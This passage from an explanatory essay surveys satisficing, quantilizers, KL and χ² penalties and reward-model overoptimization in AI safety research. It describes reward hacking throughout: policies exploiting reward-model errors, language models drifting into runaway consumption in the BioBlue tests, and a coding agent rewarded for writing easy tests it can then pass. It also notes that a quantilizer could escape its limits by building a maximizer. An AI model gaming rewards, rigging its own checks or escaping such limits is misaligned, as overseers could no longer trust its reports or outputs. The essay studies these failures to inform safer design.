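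1. Work backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could get from each situation and after each action.
2. Choose a candidate action freely. If it can't deliver the target, assign it the nearest total that it can deliver, and pair it with an action that misses in the other direction. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
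3. Take the action, see what happens, and set a new target for the new situation. The rule for setting it ensures that the targets for all the possible situations, together with any gains from this step, average out to the previous target.
4. Repeat until the task ends.

Suppose a robot has to bring home an average of 6 logs, and its only choices are a small cart that carries exactly 4 and a large one that carries exactly 9. It takes the small cart with 60% probability, since 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.

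Now suppose the robot can instead walk to a nearby wood, where it can collect anything from 0 to 8 logs, or to a distant one. The road to the distant wood is open half the time. If it is open, the robot can collect up to 20 logs, and otherwise it gets none. The expected total from the distant wood can be anything from 0 to 10, and a target of 6 is 60% of the way up this range. If the robot goes there and the road is open, its new target is 60% of the way from 0 to 20, or 12. If the road is closed, its new target is 0, so the average target is still 6.

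Since every step preserves the average, the expected total at the end equals the original target. Dima and colleagues prove a more general result for goals with several quantities, such as buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. Instead of keeping its target between a minimum and a maximum, the agent keeps its targets inside a region whose corners are the results of a few reference policies. The guarantee holds only if the agent can achieve the target, the task is finite and no situation recurs, and the agent has a correct model of what each action causes.

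The guarantee covers only the average. Going to the distant wood gives the robot 12 logs or none, while the nearby wood gives it 6 for certain. The robot could also meet the target on average by collecting as much as possible with a probability of 60% and otherwise doing nothing. Choosing a target instead of a maximum therefore doesn't rule out extreme behaviour.

However, many policies usually meet a target, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring policies whose results vary little or that stay close to a default policy. They also suggest avoiding situations from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable if it malfunctioned. They advise against minimizing any of these measures outright, because that would be another form of extreme optimization, and recommend that the agent instead choose actions at random, with better-scoring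 ones more likely.

If the number of logs is all that matters, the robot gives up 4 logs on average by aiming for 6 instead of 10. The design makes more sense when the number of logs isn't a complete measure of value. Someone who asks for 6 logs may want a fire this evening and have no use for more wood.

### Language models with bounded goals

An agent may fail to respect a limit even when its instructions and rewards make the limit clear. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They gave each model a set of simple simulations, with ten trials of 100 steps each. At every step, the model read a short description of the current state, chose how much to harvest or consume, and saw its reward.

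The summary below also draws on Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable crop | Harvest potatoes steadily and leave enough to regrow | One model harvested too little, the other too much, but neither wiped out the crop |
| One bodily quantity | Keep it near a target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
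| Two bodily quantities | Keep both near their targets | Both models often pushed one quantity far too high, and sometimes neglected the other |
| Two goods with diminishing rewards | Divide up to 10 units per step between them | Both models often collected only one good, but did much better with a hint to balance them |

Many failures came after a period of good performance, and the models usually didn't recover. In the test with two bodily quantities, one model began to consume more of one resource with every step. The earlier steps still fit in the models' context windows, so a lack of space doesn't explain the change.

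Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble runaway optimization, but the objective was sound and the models failed to follow it. A model that maximized its rewards would not have behaved this way. The rewards fell when a bodily quantity went too far above its target. With two goods, if the reward for each were the square root of the amount collected, dividing 1,000 units equally would earn 44.7, while collecting only one good would earn 31.6.

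Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models may fall back on unlimited maximization when a task becomes confusing. They also suggest that models may increasingly copy the pattern of their own recent actions. A model that had raised its consumption a few times in a row might then keep raising it without pursuing any goal. The tests don't distinguish between these explanations, and much more capable models have since replaced the two tested. Even so, the results show that giving a model a bounded objective doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour.

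### What settling costs when the objective is right

When the objective and the agent's beliefs are both right, an agent that settles for a good-enough option gives up the difference in expected utility between that option and the best one. This loss may be small when choosing an apartment, but it could be enormous for the long-term future. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that a future most people would call wonderful might still have only a small fraction of the value of the best possible future. Everyone might have abundance and freedom, for example, while society makes one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or wasting most of the resources in space.

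They argue in part that the value of a future may depend on many factors that multiply together. If there are ten such factors and a society reaches 90% of the ideal on each, it achieves 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the best possible value. If it reaches the ideal on nine but only 5% of the ideal on the tenth, it achieves 5%. Either future could meet a "good enough" standard based on peace and prosperity.

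How much we lose by accepting a good-enough outcome also depends on how value grows with scale. Suppose people could eventually settle 100 billion star systems, all equally pleasant. The table compares a true value function proportional to the number of systems settled, n, with one that levels off, n/(n + 100).

| Star systems settled | Share of the best possible value if proportional | Share if value levels off |
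|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.000001% | 91% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 100% |

If value levels off, stopping at 1,000 systems loses less than a tenth of the possible value, and it could even be the best choice. Suppose 1,000 systems are guaranteed, but trying to settle all 100 billion carries a 10% risk of extinction. The attempt has an expected value of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for stopping, so an agent that maximized the correct objective would stop. But if value is proportional to the number of systems, the attempt has 90 million times the expected value of stopping.

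Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that an upper limit on value doesn't always make a good future easy to reach, because it matters whether goods and bads level off together or separately. Suppose a million systems are settled and 1% of them are full of misery. If we subtract the bad systems from the good ones before applying the formula that limits value, the future achieves over 99.9% of the best possible value. If we apply the formula to the good and bad systems separately and then subtract, the good ones are worth 0.9999 and the bad ones 0.9901, so the future achieves about 1% of the best possible value.

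Nobody can therefore say how much value would be lost by settling without knowing the shape of the true value function at scales far beyond human experience, and people's values may not determine its shape there. A planner who chose 1,000 systems as "good enough" might give up 9% of the possible value or nearly all of it.

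## Quantilization and other mild optimization

Mild optimization limits how hard an agent pursues its objective. A satisficer limits the result it aims for, but it can still reach that result by extreme means. The best-known design for mild optimization is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a 2016 workshop paper.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, meaning a trusted distribution of actions. This is often a model of what people would do, with each action weighted by how likely people are to take it. The quantilizer then chooses in three steps:

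1. Rank the actions in the base distribution by expected score.
2. Starting from the top, collect actions until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. If the last action would push the total above q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Pick one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted.

If q is 100%, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks, the agent approaches a maximizer that considers only actions in the base distribution.

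Suppose that the river town uses an AI planner, and that planners in similar towns repair the bank 70% of the time, restore a wetland 20% of the time, build a wall 9% of the time, and divert the river into the next valley 1% of the time. The objective scores the repair at 55, the wetland at 68 and the wall at 60, which are their true values. The diversion has a true value of −5 but scores 95, only because the objective leaves out the people in the next valley.

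| q | Diversion | Wetland | Wall | Repairs | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 20% | 9% | 70% | 58 | 57 |
| 50% | 2% | 40% | 18% | 40% | 62 | 60 |
| 20% | 5% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 69 | 64 |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 71 | 61 |
| 1% or less | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 | −5 |

Some selection helps the town, but too much of it floods the next valley.

### The bound on hidden cost

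Let an action's hidden cost, c(a), be the amount by which its score exceeds its true value, and suppose that this is never negative. Let γ(a) be the action's probability under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer divides the probabilities it has collected by q, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Therefore

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

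The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If 0.1% of ordinary actions are disasters and q is 1%, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most 10% of the time. It reaches 10% only if all the disasters score in the top 1%. The planner's hidden cost equals the bound at each q in the table down to 1%, because the one flawed plan also has the highest score.

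This works even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a badly specified objective that might favour lowering cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. People hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either, however well the action scored.

No rule with the same guarantee can achieve a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a rule guarantees a hidden cost of at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, wherever the costs lie, it can't give any action a probability above γ(a)/q, because all the cost might lie in that action. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within this limit by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. A rule that uses more information about the costs can still do better. If the town knew that diverting rivers was harmful,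 it could rule out the diversion and get the wetland, worth 68, every time.

Lowering q raises the expected score but loosens the bound on hidden harm. If the average hidden harm under the base distribution is at most k, the average true value is at least the quantilizer's average score minus k/q. Suppose the base distribution's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top fraction q then has an average score of 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed average value is 100 − 50q − k/q, which is highest when q is √(k/50).

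| Average hidden cost k | Best q | Guaranteed value at best q | Guaranteed value from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 60 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 90 | 49.5 |
| 0.005 | 1% | 99 | 49.995 |
| 0 | as small as possible | 100 | 50 |

Successive cuts to q usually raise the average score by less and less, while the possible harm keeps growing. If scores are normally distributed, cutting q from 10% to 1% raises the average score from 1.76 to 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and cutting it to 0.1% raises the average to 3.37. Each of these cuts multiplies the bound on hidden harm by ten.

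### When imitation or full optimization is better

Some actions might be better than they score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows for this by writing an action's true value as its score plus an unknown term, which can be positive or negative. In the base distribution, this term averages at least −k. The rule with the best guarantee then depends on how large the unknown term can be:

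- If the term has an upper limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. The best q may be 100%, which is imitation.
- If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or imitating the base distribution.
- If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

In the second case, suppose that no plan is more than 20 points worse than its score. A maximizer that chooses the diversion then guarantees at least 95 − 20 = 75, while imitation guarantees only about 57. If plans can be 100 points worse than their scores, the maximizer guarantees only −5, and imitation is better. Quantilizing is never best here. A quantilizer with q at 20% would choose only the wetland or the diversion, and if the unknown gains are all in the repairs, they could hide large losses in those two plans.

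Even in the first case, the guarantee depends heavily on how much better a plan can be than its score. With q at 20%, the planner loses at most 5 points if no plan is better than its score, but it could lose as many as 45 if plans can be up to 10 points better.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. A car had to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right, and a robot had to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the score was accurate except when the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, which Carey didn't want. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

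Agents that maximized the score did badly by the true measure on all three tasks. Quantilizers did better, but they clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, with q at 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one the theoretical guarantee covered. A shortage of data may partly explain this. The top 1% contained about 38 of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations, but only about 4 of the 380 pinball demonstrations.

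### With a perfect objective

If no action is better than its score and the average hidden cost is zero, every action that the base distribution might produce has a hidden cost of zero. The guaranteed value is then the quantilizer's average score, which never falls as q gets smaller. The agent should therefore choose the highest-scoring action in the base distribution. If the diversion really were worth 95, the planner should choose it every time, and a planner with q at 20% would give up about 26 points with no benefit.

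Restricting the agent to the base distribution helps only if the objective might be wrong about actions outside it. An average hidden harm of zero doesn't rule out harm from actions that people never take, because those actions don't count towards the average. But a perfect objective scores those actions correctly too, so the agent has no reason to exclude them. The theorem therefore gives no reason for mild optimization when the objective is perfect and the agent can estimate scores correctly.

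Quantilizing can help if the estimates are wrong, because the proof holds for any hidden cost, including the overestimates that cause the optimizer's curse. If the engineers with a million blunder-prone estimates had chosen at random from the top 2%, their barrier would have been worth about 68 on average, instead of 54. But correcting the estimates and then maximizing would still have been better.

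### Objections to quantilizers

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares it to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely to be safe even if nobody has checked each apple. It also raises the problem of where a trusted distribution would come from. A model of human behaviour will have errors, and they may be worst for unusual actions. Even an accurate model may include harmful actions more often than expected. If it describes AI engineers, for instance, building a maximizer may not be rare, so the quantilizer could escape its limits by building one, as a satisficer could. A uniform distribution over outcomes is worse still, since Turner and Tadepalli's result on power-seeking also applies to quantilizers.

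Harm can also build up over repeated choices. Suppose an AI writes a computer program in 40 steps and acts as a quantilizer with q = 50% at each step. A particular program can then become up to 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely as under the base distribution. The total expected harm would at most double if each step caused its own harm regardless of the others, but the harm in a program often comes from the combination of steps.

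Applying q once to the whole plan, rather than to each choice, lowers the limit on hidden harm but gives up much of the benefit. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent choices, each with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1. Applying q = 1% to each choice separately gains about 267 points over the base distribution, but hidden harm could be up to 10^200 times as high as under that distribution. Applying it once to the whole plan limits hidden harm to 100 times the base level but gains only about 27 points.

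The limit on the probability of harmful actions also applies to very good ones. If one plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q at 1% has at most a one-in-10-million chance of choosing it. The quantilizer is likely to choose the cure only if q is about one in a billion, and that setting could also make a one-in-a-billion disaster almost certain.

Ordinary actions may also have large unforeseen effects in both directions. Suppose 1% of them are 1,000 points better than their scores indicate and another 1% are 1,000 points worse. These effects cancel out on average for someone who imitates the base distribution, but a quantilizer with q at 1% might choose only the harmful actions and lose 1,000 points every time. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in such cases and in repeated games.

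Another objection is that a quantilizer is little more than a maximizer with a few bits of choice. A maximizer that picks the best of 2^n random samples from the base distribution uses n bits to name its choice, which will usually be near the top 1/2^n of the distribution. A quantilizer with q at 1% therefore resembles a maximizer with about 6.6 bits. Even a short message from a powerful maximizer could be dangerous if it named a program for someone to run.

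The comparison is fair, but the danger depends on the base distribution. Using seven bits to select one of 128 ordinary human plans is very different from using them to select one of 128 programs written by a hostile AI. The objection does show that q can't be made very small without losing the protection, since a q of one in a billion already allows about 30 bits of selection.

### Setting q by the objective's reliability

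A designer also has to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilizers to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but leaves open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

One proposal is to base how hard an agent optimizes on how reliable its objective has proved to be. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a 2023 post, the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen describes an agent that learns from examples a probability distribution over what people might value. Researchers test this distribution on examples held back from training, which gives a limit on how wrong it is for ordinary plans. The agent then considers every value function that could be the true one given that limit, and chooses the distribution of plans that does best in the worst case. As the tests improve, the agent optimizes harder.

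If the tests limit the average error, the result is exactly a quantilizer. With Gillen's own measure of reliability, the agent sometimes also avoids the highest-scoring plans, because their scores are too uncertain. Gillen also suggests that the agent can apply the limit to a whole plan without generating it all at once, by drawing one step at a time with probabilities that depend on the earlier steps.

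The limits may be much too loose, though. Gillen cites a program that reads handwritten digits, for which theory could guarantee only an error rate below about 16%, although the estimated error was 1.8%. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, the best q grows with the square root of k, so overestimating k ninefold makes q three times as large as it should be.

A larger weakness is that tests on ordinary plans don't limit the error for plans that never occur among them. Gillen acknowledges this, and adds that developers will be tempted to bypass the restriction because it limits what the agent can do. Gillen has since written that most of their posts from before mid-2023 don't represent their current views on how difficult alignment is.

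A commenter on the post pointed out that almost any way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst-case problem. A proof that a method is optimal therefore justifies recommending it only if one also shows that the method's assumptions about errors match the real errors.

### Penalties for leaving a base policy

Language model developers commonly use a different restraint. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to get high rewards without moving too far from a base policy π₀, the model they started with. They choose the new policy π to maximize

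$$E_\pi[U]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

U is the reward, and the KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is the relative entropy that Hansen and Sargent used to penalize unlikely forecasts, applied here to unlikely answers. The best policy is the one the Boltzmann optimizer from the railway junction example would reach from π₀ with k = 1/β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes this objective as the one modern post-training uses.

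A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single answer can become than under the base policy, whereas a limit on KL divergence restricts only the average logarithm of that increase. Suppose the reward model gives a mistakenly high score to one in a million of the base policy's answers. A policy that gives such answers 10% of the time can have a KL divergence from the base policy of only about 1.06. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 35%, so it gives such answers at most 2.9 times in a million.

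In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the reward as the true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high rewards with almost no KL divergence from the base policy while being no more useful than it. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. Giving such answers 1% of the time adds at least about 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08. Giving answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times adds a similar amount, with a divergence of about 0.00015.

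The results are much better when large errors are rarer. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility is unbounded, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit. They also looked for heavy tails in open-source reward models and mostly found none. They then searched for answers that fooled one of these models. Giving the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, for a KL divergence of about 13. But they think errors in practice probably aren't independent of utility, and future reward models could have heavier tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked.

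Another penalty, χ² divergence, averages the factor by which the policy raises each answer's probability, instead of the logarithm of that factor. The policy that gives the one-in-a-million answer 10% of the time has a χ² divergence of about 10,000, so even a weak penalty would discourage it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robot planners that optimize learned rewards, credits Huang and colleagues with showing that this penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot.

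### What happens to reward models under pressure

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its base. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimized against the imitations, the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and then fell.

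The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

A language model's output can also be optimized without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. This makes any particular answer at most N times as likely, so the bound on hidden cost is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this method can be optimal with the right N if the base model produces good answers often enough, but that a large N leads to selecting answers the reward model overrates. The paper also offers a more pessimistic method whose performance doesn't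 fall as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward too hard must reduce quality. It proposes a procedure for finding how strongly to optimize, which did better than ordinary best-of-N sampling in its experiments.

How much pressure a reward model can withstand also depends on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt, the gain over the base policy is at most

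$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence allowed. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.1%, the gain can't exceed about 3.6 standard deviations, and allowing a KL divergence above about 6.4 doesn't raise this limit.

To test the prediction, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each reward model reached at any amount of optimization pressure. This peak rose with √(log M), as predicted. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the evidence that returns diminish sharply, because log M fitted almost as well and the smallest model's results didn't show which fitted better.

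*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) claims to disprove the square-root relationship between reward and KL divergence. It shows that the best possible gain in reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences between the new and base policies in both directions. But the two results agree when rewards are normally distributed. Each divergence K is then σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ²/β, which equals σ√(2K). For other distributions, the square-root formula may overstate the gain.

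Aouad and colleagues' proof also helps explain when optimization pressure becomes harmful. To show that their limit is nearly achievable, they use a reward model that scores each answer at its average true reward given the comparisons. Any gain in this model's expected score is an equal gain in expected true reward, so more pressure eventually stops helping but never hurts. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw therefore comes from reward models that overrate the answers optimization selects. Limiting pressure protects against this when developers can't correct the scores, which fits Marklund and colleagues' finding that some proxies are useful only under light pressure.

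### The cost in performance

Mild optimization also has to be worth the loss of performance it causes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider designs that would prevent an AI from exploiting its reward even when its overseers can't detect the bad behaviour. They argue that satisficers and quantilizers restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, including the parts that are safe. They therefore expect performance to fall significantly and think that limiting optimization probably isn't worth it.

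They are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead an agent optimizes. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests has a reason to write easy ones if its training rewards it for later passing them. Developers can remove this reason by training it separately on writing tests and on passing them, and having an overseer judge whether the tests look useful. *MONA* (2025) develops this method but concedes that it doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent may still find a harmful shortcut by accident. A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean a lower reward, which makes the trade-off hard to state precisely.

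Shah and colleagues base their judgment of quantilizers on an argument rather than measurements, and note that nobody has tested most of these designs in frontier AI systems. *Quantilization*, a wiki page last edited in December 2024, likewise describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Still, the argument is strong for tasks where ordinary human plans rarely succeed. To get results that one person in a million could achieve, q has to be about one in a million, which leaves almost no protection against errors that are about as rare.

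The case is weaker if developers can restrict an agent selectively. Taylor suggests a version of quantilization that limits the agent's effects only in a chosen domain. A company might use it to limit an agent's effects on the power grid but let the agent optimize freely when it schedules meetings. The company would then lose performance mainly in areas where a mistake could be disastrous, but it would have to identify those areas in advance.
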